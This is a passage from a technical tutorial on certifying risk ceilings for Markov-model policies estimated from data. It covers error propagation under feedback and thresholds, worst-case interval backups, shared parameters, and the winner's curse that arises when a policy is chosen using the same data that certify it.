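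With ε = 0.02 the margin is 0.049, which is much larger than necessary for this event. The true probability would be highest if one percentage point moved from Failed to Worn in both uncertain columns, which would raise it only from 0.0527 to 0.0627. The path bound treats any separation as one that could change the outcome, but exceeding this budget takes three Worn steps, and one altered move rarely changes whether a path exceeds it.

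### Why flags keep errors alive

The path bound doesn't use contraction. Adding a flag to the state and computing the contraction coefficient κ of the larger matrix may not give a better bound, because the flag is a permanent record and so hinders contraction.

A machine whose flag records a past failure still has its flag set after $i$ steps, while a machine that has never failed has its flag set only if it fails during those steps. The two machines' distributions can overlap by at most the probability of that failure, so the contraction coefficient over $i$ steps is at least the probability of no failure. For a Good machine, that probability is 0.98 over one step and 0.89 over five. Most risk ceilings concern rare events, so their flags usually leave κ close to 1.

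Without a flag, the machine with replacement has κ = 0.5. If ε is 0.002, the margin for the probability that the machine is Failed at a given step is at most 0.002, even at step 50. The probability that it fails at least once in 50 steps needs the flag, and merging the flagged states gives the original machine, which has κ = 0.98. The contracting bound on the margin is 0.032, sixteen times as large, and the overlap bound is 0.049.

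If the analyst keeps the flagged states separate instead of merging them, κ is 1, because a machine that has just failed will next be Good with its flag set, and a machine that has never failed can't reach that state in one step.

Counters have a stronger effect than flags. In the budget example, a machine that has just failed with a count of 0 needs at least four steps to reach a count of 3, because replacing it uses the first step. Until then, its distribution over states doesn't overlap with that of a machine already over budget, so the coefficient is 1 for up to three steps and at least 0.98 for four. Over a horizon of five steps, contraction barely improves on the additive bound, and the overlap bound is smaller than both for ε = 0.02.

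### Reacting to the whole population

Mean-field control is the study of large groups of similar individuals whose moves depend on the distribution of the group. In *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2023) apply it to a shared-vehicle service, using data from Shenzhen. Each idle vehicle's next move depends on its own location and where the rest of the fleet is. The operator may have to keep enough vehicles in every district, which is a limit on the fleet's distribution. A policy can satisfy this limit under the estimated transitions and violate it under the true ones, so their algorithm allows for the model's uncertainty when it chooses a policy.

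Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control*, distinguish open-loop control, where individuals rely on a distribution computed from the learned model, from closed-loop control, where they observe the actual distribution. If a fleet manager computes a schedule of inputs from the estimated model and follows it whatever happens, both runs receive the same inputs and the earlier bound applies. If the manager instead reacts to the fleet's actual distribution, the two runs' inputs differ as soon as their distributions do.

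Vides excludes this case from his propagation result and gives no bound for it. The bounds in the rest of this section are not in his paper, though they follow from the same steps. Take his additive model, $p_{t+1} = \alpha W p_t + (1-\alpha)V u_t$, with the linear rule $u_t = K p_t$, where $K$ is a column-stochastic matrix that turns the state distribution into resource shares. The difference between the two runs is

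$$\hat p_{t+1} - p_{t+1} = \alpha \hat W(\hat p_t - p_t) + (1-\alpha)\hat V K(\hat p_t - p_t) + \alpha(\hat W - W)p_t + (1-\alpha)(\hat V - V)Kp_t.$$

The first term is at most $\alpha e_t$ in L1 norm. The second, which would vanish if the inputs were the same, is at most $(1-\alpha)e_t$. The last two together add at most ε. Hence

$$e_{t+1} \le \alpha e_t + (1-\alpha)e_t + \varepsilon = e_t + \varepsilon.$$

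The feedback can put back all the error that the weight α had removed, which leaves the additive bound.

### How steep the rule is

A gentle rule keeps much of the forgetting. Let $L$ be the greatest factor by which a rule can enlarge the L1 distance between two state distributions when it turns them into inputs. The recursion becomes

$$e_{t+1} \le \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)L\big)e_t + \varepsilon.$$

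A fixed schedule has $L = 0$. For a linear rule, $L$ is the contraction coefficient of $K$, so it can't exceed 1. A rule that moves at most 20% of the resources in response to any change in the distribution has $L = 0.2$. With $\alpha = 0.65$, as in Vides's calibration, and a known start, the bounds after twelve steps are:

| Steepness $L$ | Factor on the old error | Bound on $e_{12}$ | Margin if ε = 0.01 |
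|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 2.8ε | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 3.5ε | 0.018 |
| 1 | 1 | 12ε | 0.060 |
| 1.5 | 1.175 | 33.9ε | 0.169 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 101.8ε | 0.509 |

Vides also allows quadratic rules, which build on his earlier paper, *Identifying Probability Localization Dynamics via Structured Stochastic Liftings* (Vides, 2026). That paper stacks the state probabilities $p_i$ and their products $p_i p_j$ into one longer probability vector. In the version he uses for feedback, each block has weight one half, and a column-stochastic matrix converts the vector into resource shares. The products can change twice as fast as the probabilities, so $L$ is at most $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 1.5$. A rule that gives the first resource the share $(p_1 + p_1^2)/2$ comes arbitrarily close to this limit when $p_1$ is near 1.

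Steep feedback can amplify the actual error as well as the error bound. Suppose a fleet is split between two depots and its distribution evolves by $p_{t+1} = 0.65\,p_t + 0.35\,u_t$. A feedback rule sets the first depot's share of $u_t$ to $\tfrac12 + 2(p_1 - \tfrac12)$, which doubles any imbalance. If the model starts at an even split and the real fleet has 51% at the first depot, the gap of one percentage point grows by a factor of 1.35 per step and reaches about 4.5 points after five steps, even though the model's matrices are exact.

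Reversing the rule, so that it sends vehicles to the emptier depot, leaves $L$ at 2 but shrinks the gap in one step from one point to a twentieth of a point. The bound using $L$ is therefore the same for both rules. An analyst can account for the benefit of a corrective rule by computing the contraction of the whole closed loop, including the feedback.

The mean-field papers also assume that $L$ is finite, although they measure distance differently. *Efficient Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the assumption mild because designers usually choose policies that satisfy it, such as neural networks with suitable activation functions. The assumption is enough for a theorem that holds for some finite constant, but a certificate requires the constant's value. With $L = 2$ and ε = 0.01, the error bound already spans half of the range from 0 to 1 after twelve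 steps.

The distribution follows the model's equation exactly only in an infinitely large population, so bounds for a small fleet must also account for its size. Bayraktar and Kara add a term for finite groups to their performance bounds. In one of their examples, individuals choose between two positions and want an even split. If each chooses by tossing a fair coin, an infinite population splits exactly in half, but two individuals land in the same position half of the time. A limit on crowding could therefore hold with certainty in the model and fail half of the time for the pair.

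### Thresholds that switch the regime

Managers often use thresholds instead of smooth rules. In Vides's model, the state may select the regime, as long as the rule uses only information available before the action. If the action affects the regime, the change takes effect at the next step. Near a threshold, a tiny error in the distribution can put the two runs in different regimes, and no finite $L$ bounds the jump. Replacing the threshold with a narrow ramp doesn't help much, because a rule that moves all resources from one use to another as the Worn share rises from 0.12 to 0.14 has an $L$ of up to 50.

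The analyst can often show that the regimes are the same in both runs. Suppose the manager switches to intensive maintenance whenever the Worn share exceeds a threshold $c$. The estimated and true shares differ by at most $e_t/2$, so if the estimated share is further than that from $c$, both runs have the same regime at step $t$. The analyst checks this one step at a time, because the bound $e_t$ relies on the regimes having matched at all earlier steps. As long as every check succeeds, the earlier recursion for common regimes remains valid.

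For a large fleet of machines with replacement, all Good at the start, with ε = 0.02 and κ = 0.5, the check gives:

| Step | Estimated Worn share | Margin $e_t/2$ | Distance to $c = 0.15$ | Distance to $c = 0.13$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0800 | 0.0100 | 0.0700 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.1080 | 0.0150 | 0.0420 | 0.0220 |
| 3 | 0.1182 | 0.0175 | 0.0318 | 0.0118 |
| 4 | 0.1219 | 0.0188 | 0.0281 | 0.0081 |

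Neither run switches when the threshold is 0.15. At 0.13, the check fails at step 3 because the true share could be as high as 0.1357. In a fleet of 400 machines that move independently, a share of 12% would have a standard deviation of about 0.016 from chance alone, so even a threshold of 0.15 would not be safe.

When the check fails, the analyst can add the size of the possible jump to the error margin. Suppose intensive maintenance changes the Worn column from (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and the analyst knows both regimes' columns to within 0.02. The two Worn columns are 0.6 apart, but the difference affects only the Worn machines, so the jump at step 3 adds at most $0.6 \times 0.1357 = 0.081$ to the state-distribution error. A second possible jump at step 4 brings the margin at step 5 to 0.094. The estimated Good share at step 5 is 0.854, so a floor of 0.80 would leave the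 policy unresolved.

A better method is to list the regime schedules that the true fleet could follow and run the estimated model on each one. The true fleet is then compared with an estimate on the same schedule, so no jump arises. Repeating the check at each step along every branch limits the list, here to three schedules: no intensive maintenance, intensive maintenance at step 3 only, and intensive maintenance at step 4 only. The estimated Good shares at step 5 are 0.854, 0.868 and 0.890, each with a margin of at most 0.0194. All three stay above the floor of 0.80 even after subtracting the margin, so the policy passes. Each doubtful step can double the number of schedules, so the method suits rules that come near their threshold only a few times.

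Thresholds don't cause this problem when they apply to a single machine's own history. A crew that overhauls each machine after its third Worn step follows an equally abrupt rule, but two machines with the same history reach that step at the same time.

### Path events when the population sets the inputs

A limit may concern the path of one machine while the manager's inputs depend on the whole fleet. The linked draws still work, with a larger chance of separation. If the two runs of Vides's additive model have inputs $\hat u_t$ and $u_t$, the columns of an individual's transition matrix differ by at most $\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)\|\hat u_t - u_t\|_1$, and the last distance is at most $L e_t$. The margin for any event on the path is therefore

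$$1 - \prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)L e_t}{2}\right),$$

where any factor below zero counts as zero.

For $\alpha = 0.65$, $L = 1$, ε = 0.01 and twelve steps from a known start, this is 0.162. A fixed schedule of inputs would give 0.058. If the manager sees only an estimate of the fleet's distribution, the error in that estimate also widens the gap between the inputs. The analyst then has to add the L1 norm of that error to $e_t$ inside the product, and include it in the same way when bounding $e_t$ itself.

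## Tightening a bound that leaves the policy unresolved

A policy can stay unresolved for two reasons. Some process that fits the data may break a limit, in which case only more data can help. Or every process that fits the data may meet the limits, but the margin is too loose to show it. Vides warns of the second case, because matrices with very different entries can give similar predictions.

For the machine, the bounds based on a single ε required between 36,600 and 39,600 observations in each uncertain column. Part of that requirement comes from applying the error of the worst-estimated column to every step, even if the machine is rarely in that state. The recursion also assumes that every misplaced unit of probability changes the outcome of a run, and that these changes never cancel. The largest part comes from the L1 bound itself, which is loose for rare events. With 2,500 observations,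 the standard error of the estimate 0.02 is 0.0028, but Weissman's inequality allows an error of 0.033.

### Weighting each column's error by its visits

The cheapest improvement needs only a different way of splitting the error. Let $\varepsilon_s$ bound the L1 error of column $s$ alone. The earlier derivation added and subtracted $\hat P p_t$. Adding and subtracting $P\hat p_t$ instead gives

$$\hat P \hat p_t - P p_t = P(\hat p_t - p_t) + (\hat P - P)\,\hat p_t.$$

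The true matrix now carries the old error forward, and like any column-stochastic matrix it can't enlarge it. The new error is a sum of column errors weighted by the estimated distribution $\hat p_t$, which the analyst knows. Hence

$$e_{t+1} \le e_t + \sum_s \varepsilon_s\, \hat p_t(s), \qquad e_H \le e_0 + \sum_s \varepsilon_s N_s, \qquad N_s = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\hat p_t(s).$$

$N_s$ is the expected number of steps the policy takes from state $s$ under the estimated model. A state with no data has $\varepsilon_s = 2$, so it adds $N_s$ to the margin. $N_s$ is only 0.001 if the policy reaches the state once in a thousand runs and leaves it permanently at the next step.

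Over five steps, the machine makes on average 4.36 steps out of Good, 0.42 out of Worn and 0.21 out of Failed. The Failed column is exact, so from a known start the margin is $(4.36\,\varepsilon_G + 0.42\,\varepsilon_W)/2$. If the other two columns have equal numbers of observations, this is hardly better than the old bound, and about 36,300 per column are still needed. But a machine that runs until it fails makes on average 36.7 steps out of Good and only 5.3 out of Worn, so under the old bound the steps out of Worn determined how many machines were needed. With visit weights, 47,500 steps out of Good and 6,900 out of Worn are enough. About 1,300 machines supply these, compared with 7,400 for the single ε.

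The drawback is that the recursion now depends on the contraction coefficient of the true matrix, which is unknown. The analyst can still bound it. If κ is the coefficient of $\hat P$, two true columns are at most $2\kappa + 2\varepsilon$ apart, so the true coefficient is at most $\kappa + \varepsilon$. For a chain that quickly loses dependence on its starting state, the recursion can therefore use both the visit weights and a slightly weaker contraction.

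Chow and colleagues prove a discounted version of the visit-weighted bound for expected total reward. Its weights are discounted visits under the true model. Because the L1 distance is symmetric, the proof also works with the two models swapped. The weights are then discounted visits under the estimated model, which the analyst can compute.

### Evaluating the policy against the worst model

The visit-weighted margin adds $\varepsilon_s/2$ for each visit to state $s$. This assumes that the misplaced probability moves from a state where the bad event is impossible to one where it is certain. Backward recursion instead calculates how likely the bad event is from each possible next state and uses those probabilities.

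Let $u_k(s)$ be the largest probability, over all models that the error bounds allow, that the bad event happens within the next $k$ steps from state $s$. At the end of the horizon, $u_0$ is 1 in the bad state and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$u_k(s) = \max_{q \in Q_s} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, u_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $Q_s$ is the set of columns that the data allow for state $s$. Each application of this formula to one state is a backup. If $Q_s$ contains every column within $\varepsilon_s$ of the estimate in L1 distance, the maximum is easy to find. We move $\varepsilon_s/2$ of probability to the next state with the largest $u_{k-1}$, and take it from the states with the smallest values first. For an achievement floor, the analyst minimises instead.

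Chow and colleagues show that this worst-case evaluation never gives a looser guarantee than a penalty on the reward in each state, although it takes longer to compute. This holds for the probability of an event because all values lie between 0 and 1, so moving $\varepsilon_s/2$ of probability changes their average by at most $\varepsilon_s/2$, which is the penalty.

The recursion's gain depends on the event. For the machine's failure, the worst-case calculation over L1 balls lowered the requirement from 39,600 to about 32,000 observations per column. The gain is modest because moving a machine from Good to Failed does turn a safe run into a failed one.

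The difference is much greater for the budget of two Worn steps in five. The path bound required about 29,500 observations per column to certify a ceiling of 0.10. In the worst model, each uncertain column moves $\varepsilon/2$ of probability to Worn, first from Failed and then, once Failed reaches zero, from Good. Even with $\varepsilon = 0.085$, the probability of exceeding the budget is just below 0.10, so about 1,500 observations per column are enough.

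### One backup with exact intervals

The same recursion works with an interval model. Suppose each uncertain column has 2,500 observations with the same frequencies as before. Exact Clopper–Pearson intervals for all six entries, each with failure probability 0.05/6, give ranges in the Good column of 0.8832 to 0.9152 for Good, 0.0663 to 0.0954 for Worn and 0.0134 to 0.0286 for Failed.

Take a Good machine with two steps to go. With one step to go, the worst-case failure probabilities are the upper ends of the failure entries, 0.0286 from Good and 0.0626 from Worn, and a failed machine has value 1. To find the worst column:

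1. Give every entry its lower end. These add up to 0.9629, which leaves 0.0371 to distribute.
2. Raise Failed, the entry with the highest value, to its upper end. This uses 0.0152.
3. Give the remaining 0.0219 to Worn, which has the next highest value. Worn rises to 0.0882, below its upper end, and nothing is left for Good.

The worst column is (0.8832, 0.0882, 0.0286), and the backup gives

$$u_2(\text{Good}) = 0.8832 \times 0.0286 + 0.0882 \times 0.0626 + 0.0286 = 0.0594,$$

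compared with 0.0420 under the estimated model. Continuing in the same way gives the following values.

| Steps to go | Estimated, from Good | Worst case, from Good | Worst case, from Worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0286 | 0.0626 |
| 2 | 0.0420 | 0.0594 | 0.1052 |
| 3 | 0.0644 | 0.0903 | 0.1396 |
| 4 | 0.0866 | 0.1207 | 0.1701 |
| 5 | 0.1084 | 0.1502 | 0.1987 |

The worst-case failure probability over five steps is 0.1502. The ceiling is 0.15, so the slack is −0.0002 and the routine remains unresolved.

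The normal approximation is quicker to calculate and would have led the analyst to certify the policy. It puts the ends of each interval 2.64 standard errors from the estimate, and the same recursion then gives 0.1449. But these intervals are symmetric, while the exact interval for a rare event extends further above the estimate than below it. In the Good column, the approximate upper end for failure is 0.0274 instead of 0.0286, and that difference applies at more than four steps out of five. If the true probability were 0.0274, the chance of seeing 50 or fewer failures in 2,500 steps would be 0.011. The analyst allowed only 0.0042 for this error, so the approximate figure doesn't have the stated confidence.

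With 2,600 observations per column, the exact worst case is 0.1493 and the routine passes. The additive bound requires 39,600 observations per column, about fifteen times as many. Most of the reduction comes from the variance. An event with probability 0.02 has a variance of 0.0196 per observation, about a thirteenth of the 1/4 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for.

The analyst could also have used fewer bounds. The worst case uses only the upper ends for Failed and the lower ends for Good, so four one-sided bounds are enough, each with a failure probability of 0.0125. If the analyst commits to these four bounds before seeing the data, 1,900 observations per column give a worst case of 0.1495.

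If the bound misses the ceiling at 2,500 steps, the analyst can't record another hundred and repeat the test with the same δ, because the stopping rule would then depend on the data. Nor can the analyst try Weissman's inequality and the exact intervals, each at δ = 0.05, and report whichever certifies the policy, since the chance of an error may then be as high as 0.10. The analyst can, however, calculate several margins from a single confidence set and report the smallest without increasing the chance of an error, because all of them are valid if the set contains the true matrix.

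### Why the recursion runs backwards

Carrying an interval for each state's probability forward from the start loses information, as Škulj explains. After a step, the possible state distributions form a set that intervals on the separate states no longer describe, because a high probability in one state may only be possible together with a low one in another. The backward recursion avoids this loss by working with one event at a time.

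In Škulj's three-state example, some transition probabilities are known only to within 0.34. After three steps, the probability of being in the first state can be anywhere from 0.1966 to 0.5293. Those limits are exact for that interval model, so a better method of calculation would not narrow them.

Software can also check a worst-case bound without repeating the whole recursion. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use functions that are 1 in every bad state and that a worst-case backup doesn't raise in any state. Such a function is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. They define the backup with the best available action, but the same test works for a fixed policy with that policy's columns. One backup per state is enough to confirm the bound, however the analyst found it.

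### What it costs to let nature choose each column

The recursion picks the worst column separately for each state and each step. Researchers describe this as a game in which an adversary called nature sees the policy and then chooses the transition probabilities. The freedom to combine any allowed column for one state with any allowed column for another is called rectangularity. In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002; journal version 2005), Iyengar proves that the usual backward recursion works for worst-case values when rectangularity holds, and stresses that the recursion can't be justified without some such property. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently developed the same kind of recursion in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), and Iyengar credits them with the first efficient ways to solve the maximisation for sets built from confidence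 regions.

One family of sets in Iyengar's paper limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated column and the true one. These sets are tight where a probability is small. For the machine's Good column at 2,500 observations, such a set allows a failure entry of at most 0.0281, close to the exact interval's 0.0286, while the L1 ball allows 0.0531. However, the size of these sets comes from a large-sample approximation, so they don't provide the finite-sample guarantee that a certificate needs.

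A rectangular set is safe to use because it contains every matrix whose columns satisfy the bounds, including the true one if the bounds are valid. It also contains combinations that can't occur. Most real systems have fixed probabilities, but the worst-case calculation may use a different column each time the system returns to a state. Suppose a machine fails with an unknown probability $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6 at every step, and the bad event is a first failure at exactly the second step. For any fixed $q$, the probability of this event is $(1-q)q$, which is at most 0.25. Using 0.4 for the first step and 0.6 for the second gives $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. A ceiling of 0.30 would therefore leave this machine unresolved, although the event's probability is below the ceiling for every fixed $q$.

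Iyengar shows that letting the column change between visits does not loosen the bound for discounted rewards over an unlimited horizon if the policy always uses the same rule, because the worst response to such a policy is to choose the same column at every visit. Over a finite horizon, the worst column can depend on the number of steps left, so letting it change may loosen the bound, as the example shows.

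For the original machine there is no such loss. Failed always has the highest value, Worn the next and Good the lowest, so the same columns are worst at every step. One fixed matrix, with every entry inside its interval, therefore gives the full 0.1502. As long as the confidence set contains that matrix, no method of propagating the error can certify the routine, so refining the calculation further won't help and the analyst needs a smaller set.

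### Parameters shared between transitions

Engineering knowledge can shrink the set without new data. The same power supply may serve many parts of a system, or the same weather may affect every route a vehicle takes, so errors in different columns can't vary independently.

Suppose engineers know from the design that a Worn machine is exactly 2.5 times as likely to fail in the next step as a Good one. If θ is the failure probability from Good, then the failure probability from Worn is $2.5\,\theta$. With 2,500 observations per column, the Good column's interval limits θ to at most 0.0286. The Worn column's interval limits $2.5\,\theta$ to at most 0.0626, and therefore θ to at most 0.0250. The data on Worn machines thus lower the upper bound on θ, and the worst-case failure probability over five steps falls from 0.1502 to 0.1366. The routine now passes on the same data that had left it unresolved.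 The ratio has to come from outside the data, because a ratio calculated from the estimates 0.02 and 0.05 would itself be uncertain.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, develop this idea for large models. In one of their examples, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. A command gets through with probability $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the coefficients $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known for each rover position and the channel reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are unknown. Every interval learned from data restricts the same pair $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, and the pairs that satisfy all the restrictions form a region that contains the true pair with probability at least $1-\delta$. This region also gives a useful interval for a position the rover never visited, because the probability there depends on the same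 pair.

This region isn't rectangular, because the same parameters must apply at every state and action, and finding the best policy for the worst case is then NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set so that the recursion works again. Their tightest enlargement allows the worst-case parameters to be chosen from the region separately for each state and action, and solves a linear program at each backup. Another needs less computation. It finds the smallest and largest value of each transition probability over the region once, then uses these as an ordinary interval model, as the machine calculation above does. A third keeps only an interval for each parameter, which discards the connections between parameters.

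They tested the three methods on six benchmark problems, each in three sizes, with models of up to 1.7 million states. For each they sampled 100,000 runs with random actions, built the sets at confidence 0.999, and bounded the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model. The comparison method was an interval model that already pools the counts of transitions with identical formulas. For the smallest aircraft and rover problems, the bounds on the probability of satisfying the requirement were:

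| Uncertainty set | Aircraft | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals with pooled counts | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0 to 0.797 |
| Interval for each parameter | 0.618 to 0.828 | 0.177 to 0.833 |
| Refined interval for each transition | 0.719 to 0.767 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Separate choice from the region | 0.725 to 0.761 | No result within two hours |

With an achievement floor of 0.70, the aircraft policy would be unresolved under the pooled intervals and certified under either of the last two methods. The refined intervals took 5.7 seconds to build and solve, compared with 4.0 for the pooled intervals and 47 for the linear programs. The linear programs failed only on the largest version of a betting problem, which would have required two for each of about 185,000 different formulas. The intervals for single parameters are less reliable, because they were looser on the aircraft problem than the pooled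 intervals they were meant to improve.

These gains depend on the formulas being right. If the formulas are wrong, the restrictions may contradict each other and leave the region of possible parameters empty. When the formulas are right, this happens with probability at most δ, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty region as evidence against the assumed structure and go back to the original intervals. A nonempty region doesn't prove that the formulas are right.

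### Collecting data where the margin is most sensitive

When the worst matrix in the smallest justified set still breaks a limit, the analyst needs more data and can use the recursion to find which states to observe more. For the machine at 2,500 observations per column, setting only the Good column to its worst case raises the failure probability from 0.1084 to 0.1445, while doing the same for only the Worn column raises it to 0.1138. Each column's contribution is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its number of observations, so one more observation of a Good machine reduces the margin nearly seven times as much as one more of a Worn machine.

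Records from working machines happen to have a suitable mix. Running about 110 machines to failure supplies, on average, 4,000 steps out of Good and 580 out of Worn, and with those counts the exact worst case is 0.1493. The table compares the requirements for certifying the routine, assuming the estimated columns stay the same and the analyst fixes the numbers in advance.

| Method | Steps out of Good | Steps out of Worn | Machines run to failure |
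|---|---|---|---|
| One ε, additive bound | 39,600 | 39,600 | 7,400 |
| Worst model in L1 balls | 32,000 | 32,000 | 6,000 |
| Visit-weighted L1 errors | 47,500 | 6,900 | 1,300 |
| Worst interval model, equal numbers | 2,600 | 2,600 | 490 |
| Worst interval model, natural mix | 4,000 | 580 | 110 |

Even the bounds in the last two rows are still somewhat loose, because the intervals cover six entries at once and the recursion lets both columns take their worst values together, although their sampling errors are unrelated. At 2,500 observations per column, the standard error of the estimated five-step failure probability is about 0.012. A large-sample approximation for this probability alone would give an upper limit of 0.128 with 95% confidence, and would need only about 550 observations per column to bring that limit down to the ceiling. It has the same weakness as the normal approximation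 above, so it can indicate how much tighter the bound could be, but it can't certify the policy.

If the operator already uses the routine, the analyst may be able to measure its failure rate directly, without a model. Suppose 230 new machines run for five steps each and 25 of them fail. The exact 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is 0.149, so the routine passes. Chow and colleagues rely on the same kind of direct measurement when they assume that a company knows how well its current policy performs. The analyst needs the transition model for policies that nobody has tried, because it can combine records from different routines.

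Collecting the missing data may itself be dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) considers a learning program with a shield that blocks actions that are too risky over a fixed number of steps. In its example, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A shield based on the worst case blocks the action, so the program gathers no data on it and the interval never narrows. A shield based on the best case allows the action and so produces the data, but may break the limit. The paper's method recomputes the shield as the intervals narrow, so a shield that starts out cautious can permit more later. An operator with an unresolved routine faces the same choice, but can often avoid it by testing machines on a bench, where a failure does little harm.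 The remaining option is to keep the history already observed and search for the policy with the best worst-case performance over its confidence region, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) do in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

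## Choosing a policy with the same data

An operator whose routine stays unresolved will usually use the existing records to look for a better one. The choice then depends on the errors in those records, so a bound that is valid for a policy fixed in advance may not hold for a policy chosen this way.

### How a search selects for error

Suppose the operator can choose among 20 lubricants for Good machines and 20 repair methods for Worn ones. A routine pairs one lubricant with one repair method, so there are 400 routines built from 40 columns. The records contain 2,500 steps for each column. Unknown to the operator, every lubricant has the same true column, (0.89, 0.08, 0.03), and every repair method has the same true column, (0.49, 0.45, 0.06). Every routine therefore fails within five steps with probability 0.1533, so none meets the ceiling of 0.15.

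The 20 estimates of the failure probability from Good scatter around the true value of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.0034, and the lowest is on average 1.87 standard errors below it, at about 0.0236. For the repair methods, the lowest estimate is about 0.0511, while the true value is 0.06. If the analyst picks the lubricant and the repair method with the fewest recorded failures, the estimated model typically gives a five-step failure probability of about 0.124, which makes the routine look comfortably acceptable even though it is no better than the other 399.

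A confidence limit for this routine alone doesn't solve the problem. The five-step estimate has a standard error of about 0.0127, so the usual 95% upper limit is about 0.145, and the analyst would certify a routine that exceeds the ceiling. This limit uses a large-sample approximation, but an exact limit for a single routine would have the same flaw.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the bias to Jensen's inequality. On any data set, the lowest estimate is no higher than the estimate for any particular policy. Averaging over data sets gives

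$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\pi \hat C(\pi)\Big] \le \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\hat C(\pi)\big],$$

so the winner's estimate is too low on average even if every single estimate is right on average. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists the names that different fields have given this effect, among them the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and post-decision surprise.

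A model with good overall accuracy can still overstate the value of the policy chosen with it. In a case study on refugee matching, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) found large and stable estimated gains that were entirely spurious, although the models had passed cross-validation and calibration checks. Those checks measure average error, but a search for the best policy favours the few cases where the model is most optimistic, which are often rare in the data. The paper concludes that analysts shouldn't evaluate policies with a fitted model at all. That conclusion is too strong for a small Markov model, where the analyst can bound the error of every column, including the rare ones, but a good average fit can't replace those bounds.

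### Covering the model or covering the policy

A bound on the whole transition matrix survives the search. If every column lies within its error limit, the margins derived from those limits are valid for all policies together:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat C(\pi)-C(\pi)|\le m(\pi)\ \text{for every }\pi\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The policy that the analyst eventually picks is one of them, however the analyst picked it. A bound on one policy's event probability makes a weaker promise:

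$$\Pr\big(|\hat C(\pi)-C(\pi)|\le m(\pi)\big)\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{for each fixed }\pi.$$

Different datasets are misleading about different policies, and a search over policies tends to select one that the observed data are misleading about. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of $|\Pi|$ policies has a false bound can be as high as $|\Pi|\delta$. Vides therefore requires simultaneous coverage or independent validation whenever the data influence the choice.

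In the example, the model-wide bound must cover 40 columns instead of two. With Weissman's inequality, this increases the data needed per column for a given ε by about 55%. The alternative is to bound each policy's probability directly, with a failure probability of $\delta/|\Pi|$ for each bound.

To compare the two, suppose the best-looking routine has the original machine's estimated columns, and so an estimated failure probability of 0.1084. The table shows how many observations per column this routine needs to pass at δ = 0.05. The first three rows are only rough because they use the large-sample approximation.

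| What the bound covers | Observations per column |
|---|---|
| One routine's failure probability, routine fixed in advance | 550 |
| The failure probabilities of 400 routines | 2,700 |
| The failure probabilities of $10^{13}$ schedules | 12,000 |
| Two columns, routine fixed in advance | 1,900 |
| All 40 columns | 3,800 |

The $10^{13}$ schedules are the $400^5$ combinations possible if the crew may change the lubricant and the repair method at every step. The bound on all 40 columns covers these schedules, and every policy that reacts to a machine's history, without requiring more data. On these figures, it needs less data than correcting for the number of policies once there are more than about 6,500 of them. For a shorter list, the correction needs less data because it doesn't have to allow for errors in different columns all pushing the result in the same direction.

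The correction is mild because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025, *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*) explain this with the trajectory tree method, an older technique for planning with a simulator. A trajectory tree starts at the present state, draws one random next state for each action, and repeats this from every new state until the horizon. Any policy follows a single path through the tree, with the same probabilities as in the real system. The same trees can therefore be used to evaluate every policy, and the number of trees needed grows with $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$.

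They show that an estimated model averages in much the same way. Choosing one recorded transition for every state, action and step gives a small deterministic "world", and the model's value for a policy is the average over all such worlds. For models whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step, the policy that is best under the estimated model is then within ω of the true optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a total number of samples of order

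$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\omega^2}\ln\frac1\delta+\frac{|S|^2|A|H^4\ln|A|}{\omega^2}.$$

The second term comes from choosing the policy with the same data. It equals the factor in front of $\ln(1/\delta)$ multiplied by $|S|H\ln|A|$, the logarithm of the number of deterministic policies. When δ is very small, the first term is much larger than the second, so searching all the policies makes the total only slightly larger than evaluating one would.

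### Fresh data for the chosen policy

Once the analyst has fixed the routine, new records are independent of the choice, so the bound for a single policy applies without correction, however many policies the analyst has tried. In the example, 1,900 new steps out of each of the chosen routine's two columns would be enough, as would the direct trial on new machines described earlier. The analyst can instead set aside part of the old records, but must then reserve data for all 40 columns without knowing which two will matter.

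The validation records are independent of the choice of routine only until the analyst sees the first result. If the chosen routine fails validation and the analyst tries the runner-up on the same records, those records have begun to influence the choice. An analyst who expects this can name a shortlist of three routines beforehand and give each a third of δ.

The policy itself must be chosen without the validation data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested cross-fitting, a popular shortcut that predicts each record's outcome with a model fitted to the other records. The policy was still chosen on all the data. Cross-fitting generally made the optimistic bias worse, except on a synthetic data set, where it made almost no difference.

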